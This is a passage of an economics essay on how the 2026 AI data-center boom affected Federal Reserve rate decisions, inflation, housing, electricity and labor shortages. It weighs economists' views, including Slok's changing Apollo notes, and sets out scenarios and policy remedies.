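The loop is plausible but slow. An apartment building that a developer cancels in 2026 would probably not have had tenants until 2028. In the meantime, high rates reduce other spending, which lowers inflation. John Williams of the New York Fed thought in July that housing inflation was still falling, according to 信報's *聯儲局丨威廉斯指目前利率處於合適位置*. If the loop exists, it had not yet appeared in the figures he was looking at.

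### What the Fed did in 2026

In January, the Fed kept its policy rate at 3.5–3.75%, but Stephen Miran and Christopher Waller voted for a quarter-point cut (Awesome Capital, 2026). By November, Waller was arguing for the opposite, telling CNBC that "we have to do something to try to bring [inflation] back down" (Ma, 2026, *Wall Street is worried the Fed is about to wreck the economy*).

Fed officials became more concerned about AI over the summer. At the June meeting, the first with Kevin Warsh as chair, most thought that strong AI investment was helping the economy grow faster than it could sustain, and that this could make inflation more persistent, according to Newsquawk (2026). But they disagreed about what to do. Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026) describes one group that expected the AI buildout to keep pushing prices up and another that was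 more confident that falling energy prices would reduce inflation. In July, some officials thought the AI boom was already raising prices or soon would, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

The Fed raised interest rates in September and signaled no cuts through 2027, according to *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* (Roytburg, 2026). Irwin (2026) points out in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* that the increase risked putting Warsh at odds with President Trump, who had appointed him and had long demanded lower rates.

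The decision to leave the rate unchanged in October was closer than the 10–2 vote suggests. Both dissenters wanted another increase (东方财富网, *美联储10月会议纪要*, 2026), and some of those who favored waiting considered the decision "a close call" (Rogers, *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*, 2026).

中财网's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026) reports that many Fed officials observed in October that demand from the AI buildout was straining supplies and raising the prices of consumer technology. Several thought the price increases were spreading beyond the industries that data centers affect directly. Most still expected pressure from AI, tariffs and energy prices to ease eventually. Even so, almost all thought they would probably need to raise rates further, and two would consider raising them by more than a quarter point at the next meeting.

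Officials waited partly to see whether demand for AI investment would last, which makes sense if the Fed can't do much to reduce that demand itself. They also worried about what would happen if AI disappointed investors, since companies had borrowed quickly and often through complicated and opaque arrangements.

### What did Williams say in November?

On November 23, Williams gave one of the last major speeches before the December meeting. He blamed inflation on the same three things as the Fed's economists had in September, but thought the effect of tariffs had largely faded. According to Duprey (2026), in *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat*, he warned that a further acceleration in AI investment could raise prices again, especially for semiconductors.

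He also described a "two-track" economy, in which AI investment and wealthier households' spending were supporting growth while home building and construction unrelated to AI had weakened. This is very close to Slok's view, but in Duprey's account Williams doesn't blame AI for the weakness.

Williams saw almost no evidence that AI would cause more lasting inflation, according to 凤凰网's *美联储威廉姆斯压轴发声* (2026). He expected inflation to fall toward 2% in 2027 and reach it in 2028, but thought the Fed still had work to do. In *Work to Do* (2026), Sahm took his speech as a signal that the Fed would raise rates in December.

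This was a change from July, when he described "a race" between available supply and surging demand, but thought inflation had probably peaked and interest rates were in the right place. Inflation then rose in September, and the economy grew faster than he had forecast.

### Has AI raised the neutral rate?

The neutral rate is the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Economists can't observe it, so they estimate it. If it is 3%, a policy rate of 3.9% slows the economy. But if the AI boom raised the neutral rate to 3.9%, the same policy rate would no longer do so. That would be another reason for higher rates to have little effect on the economy, and the Fed might think it was restraining inflation when it wasn't.

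The boom could raise the neutral rate because AI companies want to invest more at any given interest rate. Economists at the Minneapolis Fed think it is having this effect, but that other changes are largely offsetting it. Horwich reports that the five largest investors in data centers spent $200 billion in 2024 and may spend almost $1 trillion in 2027. Alisdair McKay, one of the economists, compares this with total private investment of about $5.5 trillion. Yet private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have shrunk relative to it.

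His colleague Cristina Arellano gives another reason for expecting a modest effect. In economists' models, the neutral rate depends on how fast consumption grows. People who expect to consume much more later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. Technology makes up about 15% of what the US produces but only 7% of what its people consume. Growth in that sector may therefore raise the neutral rate less than equally fast growth in sectors such as restaurants or health care.

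But flat investment is weak evidence that the neutral rate hasn't risen much. Housing is depressed partly because interest rates are high. If the Fed cut them, home building would probably recover while AI companies continued to invest, and total investment would rise. McKay and Arellano's own explanation allows for this, since Horwich notes that a rebound in housing would put more upward pressure on rates. The neutral rate could already be higher even though total investment is flat, because the high policy rate is holding housing down.

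Rising share prices also add to demand, as in Furman's simulation. The S&P 500 rose 80% between the release of ChatGPT and late July 2026. McKay estimates that people spend about three cents more for each extra dollar of stock wealth, which adds between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption each year. The Fed may have more influence over this spending than over data centers, because higher interest rates tend to lower share prices even when they don't reduce Microsoft's server purchases.

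McKay is also less sure than Williams that price pressure from AI will pass quickly. Central banks usually ignore a one-time price increase, such as one caused by a tariff, because it stops adding to inflation after a year. McKay thinks AI's effect could last longer, since companies may keep building data centers for years. In June, Apple raised the price of the iPad Air by 25% and blamed the cost of memory and storage. The Fed would find it harder to ignore increases like that if they happened every year.

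### Could AI bring inflation down?

Before he became chair, Warsh argued that AI was a reason to keep interest rates low. If AI helps workers produce more, companies can pay them more without raising prices. For example, if wages rise by 4% a year and output per worker by 1.5%, the labor cost of each product rises by about 2.5%. If output per worker rises by 3%, the labor cost rises by only about 1%.

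His model was Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed during the technology boom of the 1990s. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* explains that Greenspan noticed that companies were becoming more productive before this was obvious in the data, and resisted calls to raise rates. The economy grew quickly without much inflation.

Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed replied that it matters whether people expect the gains. Few did in 1995, but by 1999 nearly everyone did, so investors bid up shares and companies invested heavily in anticipation, and Greenspan's Fed raised rates. If people spend the benefits of AI before they arrive, demand rises before supply does. An investor who buys a boat after making money on Nvidia shares adds to demand today, whether or not AI ever makes boat builders more productive.

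The stock market and the scale of investment make 2026 look more like 1999 than 1995. In one respect, the case for low rates is even weaker than in 1999, when productivity gains were already well established in the data. Horwich found no sign of a similar boom in three measures of US productivity through early 2026. The most refined measure, which adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment, had been trending down since 2024.

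Some evidence supports Warsh. European researchers found lower inflation in sectors where more companies had adopted AI. But they compared sectors with each other, so the result doesn't show that AI has lowered inflation overall. In the United States, official measures of software prices have been flat or rising since the release of ChatGPT, even though programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. This is partly because the consumer measure includes storage devices such as flash drives, which AI has made more expensive.

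The gains may take longer. New technologies often reduce measured productivity at first because companies have to retrain people and reorganize their work. The full gains from electricity and computers took decades to arrive. McKay also points out that the jobs AI is likely to improve first, such as programming, are not the ones in short supply, such as electrical work.

These replies are stronger than Warsh's argument when it comes to interest rates in 2026. He may still be right about the 2030s, but the Fed, which raised rates under his leadership, has to set them for an economy in which AI has so far added more to demand than to supply.

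### How Slok's advice changed

In the eight weeks after Slok's Dutch disease note, *The Daily Spark* gave several different accounts of what interest rates were doing. Apollo presents Slok as the newsletter's author, and guest writers sign their own notes. No guest signed the November 14 and 16 notes, and both Ma and 财联社 attribute the December 1 note to Slok. Apollo's summary of the note on rents names no author, but Slok probably wrote that note too.

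The rent note fits with the October claim about AI. If AI keeps interest rates high and builders build less as a result, rents will rise, giving the Fed another reason to keep rates high.

On November 14, Slok warned that the Fed was falling "behind the curve" and might have to raise rates much more than investors expected. He cited strong growth, the continuing AI boom and business surveys that he thought pointed to inflation of almost 6%. His October note used similar reasoning but said only that rates would stay high for longer.

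Two days later he wrote that higher rates were hurting the government rather than companies and households. Many companies and homeowners had locked in low rates during the pandemic. The government hadn't, and its yearly interest bill had risen from about $500 billion in 2020 to $1.25 trillion. Some of that increase is because the government has more debt.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that high rates are damaging housing and autos. Both can be partly true, because higher rates raise payments for someone buying a home in 2026 but not for someone who took out a 3% mortgage in 2021. Builders depend on new buyers, so they can suffer even if most homeowners don't. But in October, Slok attributed the Fed's trouble slowing the economy to AI companies' indifference to interest rates, and the November 16 note offers another explanation. If old fixed-rate loans are protecting most of the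 private sector, the Fed would have this problem even without AI.

The sharpest reversal came on December 1, in Apollo's *The FOMC Is Repeating the ECB's 2011 Mistake*. The FOMC is the Fed committee that sets the policy rate. In 2011, the European Central Bank (ECB) raised its main rate twice, from 1% to 1.5%, then reversed both increases by year-end as the euro area economy weakened. Slok thought the Fed was about to make the same mistake by reacting to old inflation figures.

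He now saw signs that inflation had peaked, including lower inflation expectations and a strong dollar. He expected falling share prices to reduce consumer spending, and new regulation, lower returns and more expensive borrowing to slow AI investment. In October, he had cited rising forecasts for 2027 as a sign that AI investment wouldn't slow.

In his December note, Slok argued that another rate increase would "slow the very investment that keeps inflation down". That would mean AI investment is sensitive to interest rates, contrary to his October note. The two notes could both be right if AI companies ignore small increases until lenders lose confidence, and lenders had begun to lose confidence by December. But Slok would then need to show that the companies' response had changed in less than two months. The December note also treats AI investment as lowering inflation by expanding the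 economy's capacity, much as Warsh had argued, while the October note treats it as a cause of inflation.

His advice changed less than his reasons. In both notes he expected rates to stay high for longer, and in December he wanted the Fed to hold them steady rather than cut them.

The comparison with 2011 has weaknesses. The euro area was then in a debt crisis and about a tenth of its workforce was unemployed, whereas US growth was strong in the third quarter of 2026 and unemployment was low. November's job losses, reported three days after Slok's note, fit his argument better.

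Other economists were also divided, Ma reports. Robin Brooks of the Brookings Institution feared that the Fed's tough talk was raising real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates and could cause a recession. Ed Yardeni, a veteran Wall Street forecaster, thought the Fed should reverse its 2025 cuts because the economy had never needed them. At the start of December, investors saw an almost 90% chance of a quarter-point increase at the Fed's December 8–9 meeting. Slok also objected to the timing, because the government would publish November's inflation figures a day after the decision.

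## Would the damage last, and what could limit it?

How long home building and other squeezed industries stay weak depends largely on what happens to AI. AI could make workers across the economy more productive, which would help repay the cost of the buildout. Companies could instead continue the buildout for years without much benefit to their customers, or cut their investment sharply.

Van Wijnbergen feared lasting harm because export industries lose experience when they shrink. That applies less to home building, which seems to have suffered more from the AI boom than exporters have. If builders started 130,000 fewer homes a year (about a tenth of the number David Kelly expects for 2026) for three years, they could close the gap by building 78,000 extra a year for the next five. They might not catch up that quickly, though. After the 2008 crash, many builders went bankrupt, workers left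 the trade, and home building took more than a decade to recover.

### Is AI paying off outside the technology sector?

*No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, an October note in Slok's Apollo newsletter, reports zero financial payoff from AI for American companies outside tech.

Slok had given more detail in August in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026), which looked at profit margins, the share of revenue that a company keeps as profit, at S&P 500 companies outside the seven technology giants. Margins were stuck near 6% at consumer staples companies and near 8% at other consumer companies, and energy and materials companies had lost most of their gains from 2022–23. Where margins had improved, Slok thought the improvement looked like an ordinary recovery. He concluded that AI was raising the margins of companies that sell it but not of those that buy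 it.

Margins may not show a real benefit, however. Suppose two insurers each use AI to save $10 million a year. If they compete for the same customers, they may pass on most of the saving through lower premiums, so their margins hardly change. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute writes in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* that AI could greatly increase productivity and still fail to earn large profits, which he thinks would be very good for most people.

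Other changes can also hide gains from AI. Slok reported that health care margins had halved since 2015, but ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so much of that decline may be unrelated to AI.

Output per hour of work is a better test, because it can rise even when customers get all the benefit. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, which asks whether this was a lasting change or a blip. But The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, calculates that Americans produced about 2% more per hour in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2025, close to the postwar average. It also warns that statisticians derive the figure from spending, prices and hours worked, and often revise all three. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

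On November 15, Slok wrote that companies using AI expected faster job growth than other companies did, and concluded that AI creates far more jobs than it displaces. Their expectations are weak evidence of a payoff from AI, since companies that are already growing may be more likely to try it. They also don't contradict his October note, because a company can hire more people without becoming more profitable.

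The gains may need more time. Slok raised this possibility in February, then added, "Maybe not" (Ma, 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the data*). But in October, Ma reported one economist's view that companies were becoming reluctant to pay for AI because the benefits had been so slow to arrive.

### If AI pays off widely

Whether AI repays the cost of the buildout depends on which productivity forecast is right, and Bivens compares two. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise annual productivity growth by about 0.15 percentage points over a decade. Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5 points, or roughly 1 point after subtracting the contribution of other technologies that AI would replace.

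| Extra productivity growth per year | Extra output after ten years, in an economy the size of 2026's |
|---|---|
| 0.15 points | About $500 billion a year |
| 1 point | About $3.5 trillion a year |
| 1.5 points | About $5.3 trillion a year |

Furman estimates that companies were already spending $430 billion a year more on the buildout than the earlier trend implied. If Acemoglu is right, the yearly gain would barely exceed that amount after a decade of such spending. The gains Goldman predicts would easily cover the spending.

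The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are even more optimistic. They consider growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, compared with the about 2% that Slok considers normal for the United States. But they expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", even if its abilities improve very quickly.

Home builders would benefit mainly from customers with higher incomes, and mortgages might also become cheaper. According to 董, in *AI成功带来通缩、AI失败转向安全*, Slok reasoned in his August forecast of lower long-term rates that if technology companies earned trillions of dollars from AI, prices across the economy would fall and interest rates would follow. Lower rates aren't certain, because faster growth can also raise the neutral rate.

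Relief could take years. In a University of Chicago poll cited by American Action Forum, almost 60% of the 45 economists expected AI to lower inflation and the neutral interest rate by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years. AI may also help industries such as insurance much more than trades such as roofing, in which case builders would still struggle to find electricians.

### If the boom continues without a broad payoff

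Many analysts expect the spending to continue. Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a consensus forecast that hyperscalers' capex will be roughly 3% of GDP each year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4% in 2025. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) cites Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the whole buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year.

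If spending levelled off at 3% of GDP, AI companies' share of the country's capital and construction workers would stop growing but would not shrink. Mortgage rates would probably stay high, and rents would have time to rise as Apollo warned.

Electricity would keep getting scarcer unless supply caught up. A data center finished in 2027 no longer needs construction electricians in 2029, but it still needs power, and so does every data center built since. Steady investment therefore keeps raising demand for electricity.

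The buildout probably could not go on for many years. In June, Slok said companies had already arranged so much financing that it would continue "almost no matter what in 2026". After that, he thought it would depend on demand for computing and whether the country could build enough power supply. Hyperscalers have little operating cash flow left over, so they would need lenders and shareholders to stay patient while customers saw little benefit.

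The research firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to fall in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). The analysts in Slok's consensus expect capex in 2028 to still be near its peak as a share of GDP.

### If investment falls sharply

Neither Furman nor Capital Economics expects the end of the boom to cause a recession by itself. Furman found that, in the Fed's model, it would reduce US growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second. Neil Shearing, Capital Economics' chief economist, estimates a loss of about 0.3 points.

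Much of the difference probably comes from the stock market. Furman assumes that the gains in AI shares disappear along with the investment, while Capital Economics lists falling share prices as a risk to consumer spending. Shearing's figure is close to the 0.3% that Furman thinks the buildout alone has added to GDP.

Both estimates are small partly because so much of the equipment comes from abroad. Shearing expects Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more than the United States. His colleague Stephen Brown adds that technology companies have hired few people they could lay off. He also says developers would have reason to finish data centers already under construction as long as demand for AI kept growing.

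A fall in share prices could do more damage. Bivens estimated that households would lose about $10 trillion if American shares fell from 40 times companies' yearly earnings to 30 times, which is still slightly above the long-run average. He assumed households would spend two cents less for each dollar they lost, which would cut consumption by $200 billion a year, or 0.65% of GDP. McKay of the Minneapolis Fed uses three cents, which would make the cut $300 billion. Bivens thought an otherwise healthy economy could withstand the $200 billion cut, but he wasn't sure the US economy was healthy.

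Slok's newsletter is gloomier. Apollo's *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem* warns that even a delay in AI's payoff could cause a recession, because falling technology shares would drag down the rest of the market and hyperscalers would have to borrow more. In the August forecast, Slok thought the Nasdaq could fall by half if AI failed.

Furman's estimate could be too low because the Fed's model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse. But a bust can also bankrupt borrowers, and their lenders may then lend less to everyone else. Bivens saw little danger of this when he wrote, because technology companies were still paying for most of their investment out of profits. That reason is weaker now that they have borrowed heavily in 2026.

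### What happened after the telecom bust?

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than internet users needed at the time. By Slok's figures, this investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000. Its collapse tipped the economy into what he calls the mildest recession since the Second World War.

Hyperscalers' capex of 3% of GDP would be two and a half times as large. But if three quarters of it went to imports, only 0.75% of GDP would go to American products and workers. Shearing points out that American factories made more of the equipment in the dot-com boom. The direct loss to the US economy might therefore be no larger than in 2001, even though the AI boom is larger.

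Bivens argues that the 2001 crash did not spread through the financial system because investors had mostly bought shares rather than made loans. When a company failed, its shareholders lost money, but few lenders were at risk of failing too. This was less true of telecom companies than of internet startups. WorldCom, a telephone company, owed about $41 billion when it went bankrupt in 2002, though the banks survived.

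Homebuilding increased afterwards. The Fed cut its policy rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and the average rate on a 30-year mortgage fell from about 8% in 2000 to less than 6% in 2003. Builders started 1.85 million homes that year, up from 1.57 million in 2000.

Factories did not recover in the same way. Manufacturers cut almost three million jobs between 2000 and the end of 2003 and have never restored them. Some of those workers had made telecom equipment. Many others lost their jobs as imports from China grew, and cheap credit could not bring back customers who had switched suppliers.

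The Fed would have less room to help housing after an AI bust. Its policy rate was below 4% in early December 2026, so it could not cut by as much as it did in 2001 without going below zero. Inflation might not stop it from cutting, though. In January 2001, the Fed cut rates because the economy was weakening, even though consumer prices were rising by about 3.7% a year, the same rate as in September 2026.

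### Would workers, power and money return to other industries?

Electricians could return to homebuilding quickly, since wiring a house takes much the same training as wiring a data center. But builders would have to be hiring, and if mortgage rates fell only slowly, many electricians might first spend months out of work.

Electricity would free up more slowly, because companies would probably keep running most of the data centers they had already built. A bust would mainly slow the growth in demand. In PJM's territory, the July 2026 auction has largely fixed the price of capacity until May 2029, so households and factories could keep paying for capacity meant for data centers that nobody built.

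In an AI bust, much of the money already spent would be lost, because most of it went on computing equipment, which becomes outdated within a few years. Fiber-optic cable lasted much longer, and internet companies made good use of it after the telecom bust. The nearest equivalents from the AI boom would be the power lines, grid connections and buildings.

New savings could go to uses other than AI. Slok expects long-term interest rates to fall whether AI succeeds or fails. If it fails, he thinks investors will sell shares and buy Treasuries, which would lower the government's borrowing costs and probably mortgage rates. Small manufacturers might benefit less, since lenders who had just lost money on data centers could become more cautious about all risky loans.

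### Slok's "only durable fix"

Stocktwits quoted Slok in the headline of its article on his Dutch disease note, but the quote, "The Only Durable Fix Is…", cuts off before the remedy. His argument rules out higher interest rates, since he thinks AI companies ignore them. That leaves supplying more of what AI uses or getting AI companies to use less.

No single measure is probably the only durable fix, because the three shortages have different causes. Building a power plant doesn't train electricians, and training electricians doesn't make mortgages much cheaper. Spending less on data centers would ease all three shortages, but it would also delay whatever benefits AI will bring.

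The traditional remedies for Dutch disease assume that the booming sector earns more than it spends. Angeloni describes two of these remedies. Norway and Saudi Arabia have saved the income, while the Netherlands and pre-Thatcher Britain used subsidies to protect other industries. He still thinks protecting manufacturing would probably be desirable, but he doesn't see a strategy for doing so in President Trump's tariffs.

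Subsidies are poorly suited to an economy short of workers and capital. If the government helped people pay their mortgages, builders would compete with data centers for the same electricians, and the extra demand would give the Fed another reason to keep rates high. Measures that increase the supply of scarce resources, or reduce others' use of them, make more sense.

### More power plants and grid lines

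More generating capacity would lower the price of electricity for everyone and reduce the risk of blackouts. Building enough gas plants to cover PJM's shortfall of 6,831 MW would cost about $17 billion, assuming $2.5 million per megawatt. That is slightly more than the total cost of one year of capacity in PJM's July auction, but the plants would last for decades.

Texas has shown that an American state can build power lines on a large scale. In 2005, its legislature ordered new lines to carry wind power from the west of the state to its cities. The lines were finished in early 2014, and electricity customers paid the cost of about $7 billion. China has meanwhile widened its lead in new power supply. Slok says it added roughly 550 GW of generating capacity in 2025, close to ten times as much as the United States.

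In the short run, this remedy makes the other shortages worse, because building power plants also takes electricians and borrowed money. If the AI boom ended early, electricity customers could be left paying for plants they didn't need. Long-term contracts with data centers would shift that risk to the companies that want the power.

### Training and immigration

Training more electricians would address the shortage of workers most directly, but an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Employers have to pay apprentices while they learn and take experienced electricians away from some of their other work to teach them. The boom might be over before the first new apprentices qualify. They would still be needed, since many older electricians are retiring and homes and factories also need wiring.

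Immigration works faster. During its mining boom, Australia let employers bring in skilled foreigners on temporary visas, and by 2013 more than 100,000 workers held them. Workers already in a trade may get smaller raises as a result, and newcomers also need housing. The United States, by contrast, has been tightening immigration enforcement.

### Charging data centers for the grid

If data centers paid the full cost of the equipment and capacity they require, other customers' bills would not rise to cover it. Ohio has tried a version of this since 2025, requiring large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Developers' requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. The rule apparently discouraged developers from reserving power they might never use, which should make it easier to plan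 for other customers' needs.

Such a rule covers the local grid but not the higher prices in PJM's capacity auctions. In the latest auction, data centers raised other customers' costs by roughly $3.8 billion. If data centers had to pay that too, a 200-megawatt campus would owe about $35 million a year, a little over 2% of its yearly financing cost.

A charge that small would protect households and factories without stopping many useful projects. For the same reason, it would free up little electricity. Some developers might also move to states that charge less and cause the same problem there.

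### Smaller federal deficits

The federal government could leave more savings for home buyers and factories by borrowing less. Cutting the deficit by a little over a fifth would free as much money as companies' extra spending on the AI buildout.

Something like this happened in the 1990s. The federal budget went from a deficit of more than 4% of GDP in 1992 to a surplus of more than 2% in 2000. Krugman mainly credits foreign investors for the growth of other investment during that technology boom, but the government's shrinking need to borrow must have helped. Some of the budget improvement came from extra tax revenue generated by the boom.

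Cutting the deficit is the remedy best suited to a boom that uses up capital, and it can work even if AI companies ignore interest rates. It would require higher taxes or lower public spending, which would hurt the people who pay the taxes or rely on the spending. Near full employment, the Fed could make up for the lost demand by lowering interest rates, which would help housing. In a bust, cutting the deficit would make matters worse. Bivens wants the government to be ready to spend more on unemployment benefits and food aid if that happens.

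### Saving the income, as Norway does

Norway taxes oil profits heavily and puts the state's oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad. Since 2001, governments have tried to spend no more than the fund's expected return, originally 4% a year and now 3%. This keeps most of the oil money from driving up Norwegian wages and prices, and investing it abroad holds down the currency. But Norwegians have to wait for schools and tax cuts they could afford now.

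Angeloni rules out such a fund for AI. Dutch gas revenue went largely to the state, but the gains from AI go to a small group of people, mostly through the rising value of shares in companies that are not yet public. The AI buildout also still costs more than it brings in, so there is no surplus to set aside.

That could change if AI becomes very profitable or if early shareholders sell and pay tax on their gains. But the US government would still run a large deficit, so the simplest way to save the extra revenue would be to borrow less.
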